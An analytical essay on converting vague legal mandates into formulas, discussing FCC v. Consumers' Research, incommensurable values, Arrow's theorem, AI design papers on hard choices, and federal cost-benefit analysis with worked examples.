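In 2025 a group of challengers asked the Court to make Congress supply a number. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires telephone carriers to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no rate and no maximum. It told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect contributions "sufficient" to support the programs. The FCC turned this into a formula:

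contribution factor = the fund's projected expenses for the quarter ÷ carriers' projected revenue for the quarter

For the first quarter of 2022 the factor was 25.2%, so a carrier that expected $100 million in covered revenue owed $25.2 million, which it could pass on to its customers. Consumers' Research, a non-profit organization, asked the FCC to set the factor at zero, then sued with a carrier and several consumers. They argued that the charge was a tax and Congress could not let an agency raise a tax without a numeric cap, a fixed rate or something equivalent.

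The challengers won in the appeals court but lost 6–3 in the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Kagan, writing for the majority, noted that the Court had twice refused to create a special rule for taxes. She also argued that a numerical limit would be a poor safeguard. If Congress let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion, the law would contain a cap, but the FCC could still do almost anything it liked. Under the challengers' rule, that law would be valid, while one that limited the agency tightly in words would not.

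"Sufficient" sets a floor and a ceiling, so the FCC may collect neither less nor more than the programs need. Kagan illustrated the ceiling with an example from the oral argument. A friend who is asked to order sufficient food for five people and orders 500 boxes of pizza has not followed instructions.

Kagan conceded that this ceiling limits the FCC only as much as the program's purpose does, since an extravagant program needs an extravagant sum. The case therefore depended on which services the FCC may subsidize. The Act tells the agency to "consider the extent to which" a service is essential to education, health or safety, and whether a substantial majority of residential customers already subscribe to it. It also calls for affordable rates. The majority held that a service must meet every criterion. For many years, however, the FCC had treated the criteria as factors to weigh and had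 written that a service need not meet them all. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, read the Act the same way. On that reading, the FCC could pay for something that schools badly needed even if few households had bought it.

In terms of the clinic example, the majority treated the criteria as constraints, while Gorsuch treated them as considerations that the FCC would still have to weight. He complained that weighing such factors was like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. His reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "consider". Kagan could reply that the list appears in the Act's definition of the services, and that the government's lawyer had accepted her reading. If Gorsuch is right about the wording, the majority made the mandate more precise than Congress had.

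Gorsuch mainly argued that taxation is different. As far as he could tell, the Court had never let an agency tax people in the country unless Congress had set the rate itself, apart from some old property taxes with a fixed total. He thought the FCC's record showed why. The contribution factor had risen from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% by March 2025, although Congress had not changed the statute. Annual spending had risen from $2.29 billion to $8.59 billion, nearly doubling after inflation.

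Kagan answered that some of the programs were only starting up in 1998. From 1999, the amount charged to carriers had risen from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars, or about 14% over 25 years. The rate rose much faster than the total partly because the revenue it applied to had shrunk, as Gorsuch acknowledged. To raise $8 billion, a fund must charge 10% of $80 billion in revenue but 40% of $20 billion. The word "sufficient" limits the total but not the percentage, so the two sides were partly talking about different quantities.

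Gorsuch's point about the $5 trillion law was better than the majority allowed. He agreed that a cap alone might give too little guidance, and gave the example of a $50 trillion income tax. But he thought even a ludicrous cap would have some value, because every member of Congress would have to explain a vote for it to constituents, so Congress would never pass it. His argument turns Schoenbrod's complaint about Congress into a constitutional one. Kagan showed that a number may fail to restrain an agency, but that doesn't refute Gorsuch's claim that legislators would have to answer to voters for approving it.

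The challengers also objected to the role of a private non-profit company, which estimates the fund's expenses and adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts. They said the FCC simply approved whatever the company sent. The Court upheld the arrangement because the company works under the FCC's rules, may not make policy and cannot put a figure into effect on its own. It did not matter how often the FCC actually changed the company's figures. The county board was in a weaker position because it had to build whatever its contractor's model ranked highest. But an agency that could refuse and never did would apparently satisfy the Court, even if the contractor decided everything in practice.

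Two other provisions let the FCC fund "additional" and "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health care providers. Gorsuch pointed out that the usual criteria don't apply to them. The majority declined to rule on whether Congress had given enough guidance in these provisions, because the challengers had not specifically attacked them.

### Punishing people and setting public ends

These cases suggest that the law demands more precision when it punishes individuals than when it sets public goals. Two cases about prices give the best evidence. In 1921 the Supreme Court struck down a law that prohibited grocers from charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate". In 1944 it upheld a law that told a federal commission to set "just and reasonable" rates for natural gas. The wording is nearly the same, but a grocer had to guess what a court would later call unreasonable and faced a penalty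 for guessing wrong, while a gas company learned its permitted rate from the commission before it had to comply. Congress also gave the EPA and the FCC loosely worded mandates, and the agencies gave the people affected definite figures, such as the EPA's 0.08 parts per million and the FCC's 25.2%.

Timing may also explain part of the contrast. Justice Clarence Thomas (2015), in a separate opinion in *Johnson v. United States*, argued that the Court's use of the vagueness doctrine has followed the interests of its justices. Early in the twentieth century they were hostile to economic regulation and struck down many commercial laws as vague. Around the late 1930s the Court turned to laws on matters such as obscenity and gang membership, and businesses mostly stopped winning vagueness challenges. The grocers' case falls in the earlier period and the gas case in the later one. If Thomas is right,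 the grocers might have lost had they sued thirty years later, and the two cases are weaker evidence for the pattern than they look.

Criminal law often tolerates loose standards, as *Johnson* confirmed, and the vagueness doctrine also applies outside criminal law. In 1952 the Court upheld a regulation, backed by criminal penalties, that told drivers carrying dangerous chemicals to avoid crowded streets "so far as practicable". Outside criminal law, Thomas cites a 1967 ruling against a law that required public institutions to dismiss certain employees, and *Dimaya* applied the doctrine to immigration law. What a person stands to lose seems to matter more than whether the law counts the loss as a punishment.

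Public ends can be too vague to support a delegation of power. One of the two delegations that the Supreme Court rejected in 1935 let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for industries across the whole economy, with almost nothing to define fair competition. The Court explained in *Whitman* that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. Congress need not tell the EPA how to define the "country elevators", a class of grain store, that it exempts from one set of rules, but it must give substantial guidance on air standards that affect the entire economy. Coglianese (2019) argues that the Court has applied the nondelegation doctrine coherently, but that seeing this requires looking at every dimension of the authority Congress granted, not only at whether it stated an intelligible principle. The 1935 case supports him, because the Court has upheld similar wording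 in narrower statutes, such as one that let a securities regulator prevent companies from distributing voting power "unfairly".

A better explanation is that courts accept a vague mandate when someone will turn it into a definite rule before it can hurt anybody, and when judges can check that rule against the statute. This explains most of the agency cases, though not laws like Ohio's, which juries apply directly. It also depends on the agency announcing its rule before enforcing it. If the EPA had published no ozone limit and had fined each factory according to an unpublished harm score, the factories would have been in the same position as the grocers in 1921. Even if the formula behind the score had been exact, no factory could have used it to find out what it was allowed to emit.

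## Can competing public values be put on one scale?

The D.C. Circuit's "generic unit of harm" works only if coughs, hospital admissions and early deaths can be measured on one scale. Boot (2017) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's worry that when policies promote different kinds of goods, "there seems to be no scale" for finding which policy contributes more to the common good. An objective function needs such a scale because it ranks every combination of goods against every other.

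### What a single number presupposes

*Preference and Utility* (2018), a university lecture on economic theory, gives the standard definition. A function represents a ranking if one option gets at least as high a number as another exactly when it ranks at least as high. The ranking must therefore be complete and transitive, as the ordering of numbers is. Complete means that of any two clinics, one is at least as good as the other. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. For a finite list of options, these two conditions are enough. For example, an analyst can number six clinics ranked this way from six down to one, giving tied clinics the same number.

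When options vary continuously, as ozone concentrations do, the two conditions no longer guarantee a score. The economist Gérard Debreu proved that a score does exist if the ranking is also continuous, meaning that if one option is better than another, anything close enough to the first is also better than anything close enough to the second. Some rankings with sudden jumps have scores too. For example, the county's minimum of 200 people without cars creates a jump between 199 and 200, which an analyst can reproduce by subtracting a huge penalty from the score of any site that falls short.

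Completeness is the condition philosophers dispute most. If two sites have the same score, the formula treats them as exactly tied, and it has no separate value for sites that nobody can compare.

### The case against completeness

With a weight of 2.5, clinics A and B both score 1,050. Suppose a board member who has never seen the formula studies both sites and finds neither better. If she thought they were exactly equal, one more driver near A would have to make A better. She may reasonably deny that one more driver would do so, in which case A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equal.

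The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. Raz calls such options incommensurable, but Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that philosophers use the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Some apply it to options that people can rank without being able to say how much better one is. An objective function is still possible for those options because it needs only a ranking, but not for options that are incommensurable in Raz's sense.

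Raz also thinks that some relationships depend on refusing to compare. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that people who would make the comparison have chosen a different kind of life, one without companionship in the full sense. He doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who accepted the offer would be acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. This may be less of a problem for public purposes, since many of them are conventions. For example, a state can ban the sale of votes without holding that a vote is worth more than any sum of money.

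Some philosophers reply that the board member knows too little about the two sites. Others, including James Griffin and John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness. On their view, "at least as good as" has borderline cases, just as "bald" does. A is better than B, worse than B, or equally good, but it is indeterminate which. This explanation requires few new assumptions, since everybody already accepts that words are vague. Broome also argues that vagueness and incommensurability cannot coexist, but his argument relies on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples.

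Even if Griffin is right, the weight matters more than the exact limit on journey times because it decides which clinic wins, and somebody still has to justify that weight to the residents who lose.

Chang draws a different lesson from the small-improvement argument. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal in creativity. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang thinks that a small difference of a single kind cannot make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. She concludes that the two are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.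 There is reason to be wary of her argument because it proceeds by small steps, like the argument that no tire is ever bald. If Chang is right, however, people can compare A and B intelligently even though an objective function can't record the result.

### Does choosing reveal a ranking?

The county will build one clinic, and an economist may say that the county's choice of site shows which one it ranked higher. *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) gives the usual test. A complete ranking rationalizes a set of choices if the chooser always picks an option ranked at least as high as every other one available.

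Two choices can fail this test together even when each passes it alone. Suppose the board picks B over A. A year later, another district offers the same pair, except that its version of B would serve one extra driver, and this time the board picks A. The first choice implies that B ranks at least as high as A. The second implies that A ranks at least as high as the improved B, which is better than the original B, so A must rank above the original B. This contradicts the first choice, so no complete and transitive ranking fits both decisions.

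A board that finds the sites incommensurable can still defend its choice, because it didn't pick a site that was worse than the alternative. The economist Amartya Sen calls this maximizing, and he distinguishes it from optimizing, where the option chosen must be at least as good as every alternative. A known danger of maximizing is that a county could change its plans from the improved B to A, and then from A to the ordinary B, and end up with a worse clinic than it first planned, although neither change was to a worse site.

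Broome answers that someone who chooses one option over another has also chosen it over anything worse than the rejected option, and should stick to that decision or openly repudiate it. Chang thinks that when the reasons for two options are on a par, a person can commit to one and so create a new reason to keep choosing it. A board that followed either answer would be consistent, and its later choices would fit a ranking. An analyst could estimate a weight from those choices, perhaps accurately. But the weight would describe a commitment the board made, which wasn't in the mandate and which another board could have made differently.

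The way people record choices can also make preferences look complete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this problem with the data developers use to align AI systems with human values. People comparing two alternatives have to prefer one, because the form generally doesn't accept "incomparable" as an answer. The paper adds that forcing a choice can make a fully rational person look less than rational, as it would the members of the county board.

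### Formulas for an incomplete ranking

Economists have known since the 1960s that they can do much of their work without assuming that preferences are complete. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a counterpart to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory of choice under risk, which assumes complete preferences. Two years later, Aumann reported that one of his theorems was false as stated and supplied conditions that repaired it. One condition was that a finite number of linear functions define the ranking.

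A set of functions can replace the single function. One option then ranks at least as high as another only if every function in the set scores it at least as high. If some functions score one option higher and others score it lower, the two options are unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* that such a set exists for any ranking of lotteries that satisfies the standard axioms other than completeness (the requirement that every pair be ranked), provided that the prizes form a compact metric space, such as amounts of money from zero to a fixed maximum. They also proved that the set is unique in a precise sense.

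Suppose the board agrees only that a resident without a car should count between two and three times as much as one with a car. At a weight of two, A scores 1,000 and B 900. At three, A scores 1,100 and B 1,200. Because A leads at one end of the range and B at the other, neither clinic ranks above the other. Adding one resident with a car near A does not change this, as in the small-improvement argument, but adding 101 puts A ahead at every weight in the range. The board can also reject some sites without agreeing on a weight. A clinic C that served 550 residents with cars and 150 without would score 850 at a weight of two and 1,000 at three, which is below both A and B at every weight in the range.

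Some mandates seem to rank values in strict order, so that the less important value only breaks ties. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, traces to Debreu the proof that such a ranking, though complete and transitive, may be impossible to represent with numerical scores. Suppose clean air comes first and is measured on a continuous scale, while quiet comes second and is either present or absent. At each level of clean air, the quiet option must score higher than the noisy one, leaving a gap between their scores. Gaps for different levels of clean air can't overlap, because cleaner air always scores higher. Every gap contains a fraction, so each level of clean air would need its own fraction. But a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so no such scoring exists.

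This theorem rarely matters in practice, because counts come in whole numbers and instruments round their readings. If the county puts people who can't reach a doctor ahead of everyone else, and always has fewer than 10,000 drivers to consider, it can keep that priority in a single score by multiplying the number of stranded people by 10,000 and adding the number of drivers. A computer can also sort options by one column and then another without computing a total. The moral objection to strict priority is more serious. If clean air had strict priority over quiet, the slightest gain in clean air would outweigh any loss of quiet.

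Weighted sums have their own limit, which appears when three plans score as follows on two values, such as speed and equality of care.

| Plan | Speed, equality | Sum with equal weights | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 16 |

Let the weight on speed be *p* and the weight on equality 1 − *p*, with *p* between zero and one. The fast plan then scores 10*p*, the equal plan 10(1 − *p*) and the mixed plan 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so the mixed plan never scores highest. Yet neither of the other plans beats it on both values, and a sensible board might well choose it. An analyst could not infer the board's weights from that choice, because no value of *p* would produce it.

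Other formulas select the mixed plan, such as maximizing the lower of the two scores or maximizing their product. Adding the square roots of the scores also works, giving 4 for the mixed plan and about 3.2 for each of the others. The limit therefore applies to weighted sums of these particular scores, and critics of objective functions can't use it against formulas in general.

The alternatives also rest on assumptions. Maximizing the lower score treats a 4 for speed as the same level of achievement as a 4 for equality. If two plans score (4, 4) and (3, 6) for speed and equality, the first has the higher minimum. But if the county doubles its speed scale, the scores become (8, 4) and (6, 6), and the second plan wins. Ranking plans by the product of their scores avoids this problem, because doubling one scale doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. However, products also imply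 a rate of exchange, since halving one score exactly cancels doubling the other, and the mandate specifies neither that rate nor a weight.

### When the values belong to different people

So far the board has acted as one person with divided aims. Suppose instead that three members rank three sites. The first ranks them north, south, east; the second south, east, north; and the third east, north, south. Two of the three prefer north to south, two prefer south to east, and two prefer east to north. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so no score can represent them. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

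The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining people's rankings would do better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out, he wanted a procedure that

- works for any rankings people might have,
- always produces a social ranking and never a circle,
- ranks one option above another if everyone does,
- gives nobody a personal ranking that always prevails, and
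- compares two options using only people's rankings of those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two. The theorem does not apply to the original choice between A and B, which has only two options, and majority rule works there. Arrow also assumed that each person has a complete ranking of the options. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) object that people sometimes cannot rank the options, and that social choice theory should allow for this.

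Arrow admitted only rankings as evidence because he thought that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's had no meaning. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) shows that measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't help if everyone has a private scale. If one resident rates clinic A at ten and another rates it at two, nobody can tell whether the first resident's ten is a larger benefit than the second's two. But Sen also shows that even rough comparisons of who is worse off than whom are enough to satisfy all of Arrow's requirements. The board could then choose the plan under which the worst-off resident fares better.

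The comparisons need not be exact. Sen's example is the emperor Nero, whose pleasure at the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of all the other Romans. A person can accept that without knowing exactly how to weigh Nero's pleasure against anyone else's pain. Like the board's range of weights from two to three, such partial comparisons settle some questions and leave others open.

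Richer information also brings a new dispute over what to compare. Sen distrusts comparisons of happiness alone, because people deprived for a long time may learn to want little and enjoy small things. If residents without cars have stopped expecting to see a doctor, they might report being content in a satisfaction survey. Sen would rather compare what people are able to do and be, while John Rawls compared general-purpose resources, which he called primary goods. Sen notes that if comparisons between people are themselves value judgements, someone has to combine different people's judgements about them, which looks like another problem of social choice. Sen escapes Arrow's theorem, but a county that followed him would still have to decide whose view of disadvantage to use.

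### Three theories and three design habits

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) apply these disputes to the design of AI systems. They claim that "mathematical formalism alone" cannot resolve the vagueness in what it means to call a system safe. They use the old puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap to distinguish three theories of vagueness, and link each theory to a habit among people who design or criticize AI.

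Epistemicists hold that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, even if nobody knows it. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view to preference learning, in which a machine infers people's preferences from their behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, proposes machines that begin uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as the main evidence. Ontic incomparabilists hold that even complete knowledge of the universe would not favour one cut-off over the next. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view to value pluralism and to refusal, the rejection of a system as unsuitable, as when critics say facial recognition should hardly ever be used. Semantic indeterminists hold that each community fixes the boundary by its own usage, so Romans and Persians could draw it in different places without either being wrong. The corresponding design approach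 is to adopt working definitions of bias and adjust a system until its outcomes meet them.

These links are suggestive but loose. Many epistemicists think the boundary is unknowable, which should discourage engineers who hope to find it by collecting more data. An engineer can infer a range of weights from people's choices without believing that any one weight is true. The paper also stretches "vagueness" to cover conflicts between values, which sharper definitions would not resolve.

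The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face-recognition service to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) reports that 40% of the members the service wrongly matched were people of color. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold lower than it recommended for such a sensitive task. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Engineers can measure both error rates at any threshold, but critics also disputed whether the police should be using the service at all, which those measurements can't settle.

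Dobbe and colleagues adapt Chang's idea of parity. Chang considered one person choosing between options, whereas their hard choices involve groups with different interests and unequal power. They propose deliberation, with ways for affected people to object at every stage of development. This seems right for the threshold, but the claim about formalism must also hold for formulas more capable than a single weighted sum.

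### Formulas that carry doubt

Making the formula uncertain does not avoid the small-improvement argument. Suppose a machine gives equal probability to weights of two and three and maximizes the expected score. The average weight is 2.5, so A and B tie at 1,050, and one extra driver would break the tie. The ranking is still complete and has the feature the argument attacks. Uncertainty is useful, since it gives a machine that can easily ask the board a reason to do so before building. But the machine's probabilities describe ignorance of a true weight, and Dobbe and colleagues doubt that there is always a true weight to learn.

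Instead of averaging the values, a machine can keep them separate. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes payoffs that are lists of numbers, one for each measure of value. Its model of a machine assisting a person assumes that the person falls back on a particular act unless the machine's proposal is better. This rule is consistent, but it makes the choice of fallback very important. If the county's fallback is to build nothing, the rule rejects any clinic that isn't clearly better than nothing, including one that is merely hard to compare with it.

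*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system can keep a list of options that no other option beats on every value, but it has to pick one when it acts. According to the paper, it can do so only by applying a hidden weighting, breaking the tie arbitrarily, or asking a human, which becomes impractical if it happens at every decision. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, the paper also holds that there is no right weighting to discover in such conflicts. The argument doesn't need this claim, because even if a right weighting existed, the system would still have to act before anyone had found it.

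According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Chang infers from her theory of commitment, described in *Incommensurable Values*, that a machine facing a hard choice should halt and await human input. The paper objects that she doesn't specify which kind of AI she means, and argues that arbitrary picking is sometimes permissible in hard choices. That is plausible for a program choosing between two routes to the same clinic, but much less so for the choice of clinic, because the residents who lose will want a reason.

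*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) proposes testing whether a single score is good enough. A score is adequate if its rankings agree closely enough with the judgements of people or institutions, if acting on it rarely violates a constraint, and if both results hold up under unusual conditions. These are good tests of whether a formula reaches the right verdicts, but a formula could pass all of them for the wrong reasons, or after the board had lost its power to revise it.

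Zhou and colleagues also prove a small result about context. Suppose two towns face the same choice, with identical numbers of residents at each site. In one town the last bus route has closed, and the county's rules now require it to put stranded people first. The right choice differs between the towns, but a weighted sum of the head counts alone must rank the sites the same way in both, whatever the weights. Adding a variable for the bus route can fix this, and Zhou and colleagues concede that a single score is possible in principle. But it is hard to know which variables matter and which constraints they trigger.

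This concession narrows what Dobbe and colleagues can claim. Formulas can represent incomplete rankings, strict priorities, uncertainty and rules that depend on context, so mathematics doesn't have to reduce every value to one. But it doesn't supply the weights, the fallback or the constraints. Deliberation supplies them only in the sense that people eventually agree or vote. Those people may choose badly, but residents can at least ask them why.

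The county could combine the two by letting a program decide the cases where every weight from two to three gives the same answer and sending the rest to the board. The program would reject clinic C by itself and refer the choice between A and B to the board. Whoever sets the range would then control which choices the board sees. If an official narrowed the range to between 2.6 and 3, the program would choose B, because B wins at every weight in that range, and the board would never learn that the choice was hard.

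## What happens when regulators express a purpose in money?

Federal agencies in the United States have used dollars to compare unlike goods since 1981. That year President Ronald Reagan ordered them to regulate only if a rule's benefits outweighed its costs. President Bill Clinton replaced the order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which kept the main idea and is still in force. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) credits the administrations of five presidents with generally respecting it.

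Economists call the method cost-benefit analysis. An agency adds up a policy's gains and losses in money and compares the totals, so its objective function is a subtraction:

net benefits = benefits − costs

Under the order, agencies should choose the option with the highest net benefits unless a statute requires another approach. But they should also consider effects that are hard to measure, and the order counts equity among the benefits, so officials are not meant to rely on the formula alone.

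### From a ten-dollar payment to a verdict

Few of the things regulators protect have a market price, so economists estimate what people would pay for them. They use surveys or look at choices, such as taking a safer job or buying a better bicycle helmet. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report from the economic research institute Resources for the Future, gives an example. If people will pay $10 on average to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 of them will together pay $1 million, and about one fewer of them will die. Economists call that $1 million the value of a statistical life. It is the sum of many small payments for safety and doesn't measure what any one person would accept in return for certain death.

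Sunstein (2021) reports in *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* that prominent federal agencies valued each prevented death at about $11 million in 2021. Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, rounds this to $10 million in his main example. In it, a rule to reduce fine particles in the air costs $900 million a year and prevents 100 deaths, a benefit of $1 billion. Avoided illnesses add $350 million, so the rule passes because its total benefits of $1.35 billion exceed its cost by $450 million.

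Costs and benefits often fall in different years, so analysts apply a discount rate, which shrinks later amounts by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3%, a benefit of $100 ten years from now counts as about $74 today, and at 7% as about $51.

A rule with positive net benefits passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, meaning that the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, though the test doesn't require them to do so. Sunstein adds to his example that 3,000 people will lose their jobs, and the rule passes whether or not anyone compensates them.

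Modest changes to the example can reverse the verdict. Each row below changes Sunstein's figures in one respect, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Assumption | Benefits | Costs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's figures | 1,350 | 900 | Pass |
| A death avoided is worth $5 million | 850 | 900 | Fail |
| Benefits come ten years after costs, discounted at 3% | 1,005 | 900 | Pass |
| Benefits come ten years after costs, discounted at 7% | 686 | 900 | Fail |
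| Each lost job counts as a $200,000 loss | 1,350 | 1,500 | Fail |

Standard practice leaves the lost jobs out, which has the same effect on the total as valuing them at zero. Any figure above $150,000 per job would make the rule's costs exceed its benefits. Sunstein also supposes that most of the people saved are over eighty, and asks whether saving them should count the same as saving people under thirty. An analyst who valued years of life rather than lives saved would report a much smaller benefit.

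### Whose dollars count?

Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. Sunstein notes that a very rich person might pay $2,000 for something that adds little to her welfare, while a very poor person might pay no more than $20 for something that adds a great deal. American agencies avoid the worst consequence, valuing poorer people's lives less, by using the same value of a statistical life for everyone.

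A uniform value per life can still hurt poor people if they pay for the rule. Suppose a rule costs each resident of a town $90 and cuts each resident's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. At $10 million a life, each resident's benefit is valued at $100, so the rule passes. A resident who would pay only $40 for that much safety is $50 worse off by her own reckoning. If a factory's shareholders pay instead, she gains, even though the rule's total costs and benefits are the same.

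Sunstein gives the opposite case, a rule that costs relatively wealthy people $400 million and brings relatively poor people $300 million in benefits. The rule's monetary costs exceed its benefits, but it may still increase welfare, because $300 million may matter more to the poor people than $400 million does to the wealthy.

For a short time, federal guidance let agencies put this into the formula. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees regulatory analysis, issues its instructions in a document called Circular A-4. The version it finalized in November 2023 allowed agencies to weight gains and losses by income, though it didn't require them to:

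weight = (median income ÷ the group's income)^1.4

The exponent is an estimate of how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A dollar counts as $2.64 for a group with half the median income and as 38 cents for a group with twice the median. If Sunstein's poor and wealthy groups have those incomes, the weighted benefits are $792 million and the weighted costs are $152 million. The rule now passes easily.

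The exponent can matter as much as the decision to use weights. In the clinic example, site B won if a resident without a car counted more than 2.5 times as much as one with a car. Suppose residents without cars have half the median income and residents with cars have the median income. The Circular's exponent of 1.4 gives a weight of 2.64, so B wins. An exponent of 1.3 gives a weight of 2.46, so A wins. County board members are unlikely to have a view on which exponent is right.

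According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the 2023 version of the circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 2025. The Trump administration rescinded it that same month, as Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The 2003 version is back in use. Under it, agencies should describe separately who gains and who loses, and discount at both 3% and 7%. The main rate in the 2023 version was 2%.

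Critics thought the weights made the calculation political. Fraas and colleagues, who strongly favour cost-benefit analysis, complain that the Biden administration changed the guidelines to support its social justice initiatives. But an unweighted sum also involves a weighting, because it counts a dollar as worth the same to everybody. That assumption is convenient for the analyst, but it is not an empirical finding. The stronger complaint is that the weights and discount rates came and went with a change of president, although Congress had not amended any of the statutes whose purposes they were supposed to serve.

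### Five cents' worth of dignity

In 2010 the US Justice Department tried to apply cost-benefit analysis to humiliation. Its new standards under the Americans with Disabilities Act required more clear space beside the toilet in single-user restrooms. The space lets a wheelchair user move onto the seat from the side, which is safer and often makes a helper unnecessary. The benefits the Department could price fell short of the costs by $32.6 million a year for rooms with doors that swing outward and $19.14 million a year for rooms with doors that swing inward.

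The Department had not priced safety, independence or freedom from stigma, so it worked out how much they would have to be worth for each requirement to break even:

- outward-swinging doors: $32.6 million ÷ 677 million visits a year = just under 5 cents a visit
- inward-swinging doors: $19.14 million ÷ 8.7 million visits a year = $2.20 a visit

It judged from experience that disabled people would value these things at well over 5 cents a visit, and probably more than $2.20, and it kept both requirements.

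The Department used a different kind of break-even analysis for its 2012 standards for preventing rape in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities. It put the cost of full national compliance at about $470 million a year, and estimated that more than 209,000 people had suffered sexual abuse in custody in 2008. It then assigned dollar values to the abuse and calculated that the standards would break even if they spared about 1,670 people a year, fewer than 1% of the total. The Department was solving for the number of victims, whereas the unknown in the toilet analysis was the value of dignity. *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Posner and Sunstein, 2017) reports that one of the Department's sources was a survey implying that Americans outside prison would pay over $300,000 to eliminate a case of prison rape.

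Rachel Bayefsky objected to this practice in *Dignity as a Value in Agency Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2014). She thought agencies should take dignity seriously, as a 2011 executive order had invited them to do, but should not express it as willingness to pay. Putting a price on dignity treats it as something to trade, and what people would pay to keep it depends partly on how much money they have. She wanted agencies to describe specifically what is at stake and for whom. For the toilets, that would mean explaining that a woman who now needs a stranger's help in a restaurant restroom would be able to go alone.

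Posner and Sunstein want regulators to put a monetary value on more of people's moral commitments, even when a rule doesn't directly affect those people. They imagine a consumer, John, who suffers when dolphins suffer. If a labelling rule protects dolphins, John is better off, and the amount he would pay for that protection is the best available measure of his gain. They concede that this sounds jarring, and that the law's purpose is to protect dolphins, not John. But they argue that an agency that ignores his loss treats it as worthless, and that its rule will be too weak.

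Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to make companies disclose their use of "conflict minerals", whose sale finances mass atrocities. The Commission put the cost at about $5 billion and thought that reasonable in light of the statute. Posner and Sunstein ask critics what the Commission should have done if a slightly more effective rule had cost $50 billion, or $500 billion. Bayefsky's specific descriptions would help officials understand what each rule achieves, but officials would still have to decide at some point that the next improvement costs too much.

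Even so, the prison survey measures the wrong thing. Rape in prison is wrong because of what it does to the victim. If voters came to despise prisoners and would pay only $3,000 to prevent a case, the benefit in the analysis would shrink by 99%, even though the duty to prevent rape would be just as strong. Posner and Sunstein accept that the feelings of outsiders are not the main reason to act, so their approach is safest as an addition to other reasons. It can also let in ugly preferences. Posner and Sunstein recognize that people may pay to satisfy "exclusionary" or "sadistic" commitments, and that the law puts some commitments off limits. A legislature or court has to decide which ones, because measuring what people would pay doesn't show which commitments should count.

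### The case against pricing, and for it

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique* (1981), Steven Kelman argued that an act can be right even if its benefits don't exceed its costs, because people have duties and rights. He also doubted that private purchases reveal what citizens want from government, since a person may drive to work alone but vote for better buses. The result can depend on which question the analyst asks, because people usually demand more money to give up clean air than they would pay to get it. Asking what they would pay assumes that they don't already have a right to it. Finally, Kelman thought that putting a price on something can make people value it less.

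Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling's *Pricing the Priceless* (2002) focused on cost-benefit analysis of environmental rules. They objected to discounting future deaths, which makes distant harm look trivial. At 7% a year, one death today counts as much as about 29 deaths fifty years from now. They also denied that the method is transparent, since few citizens can find or follow the assumptions behind a total. In 2005, they and Rachel Massey examined whether cost-benefit analysis would have supported three decisions that few people now regret: taking lead out of gasoline, keeping dams out of the Grand Canyon, and limiting workers' exposure to vinyl chloride. They concluded that all three would have failed a cost-benefit test based on the information available at the time.

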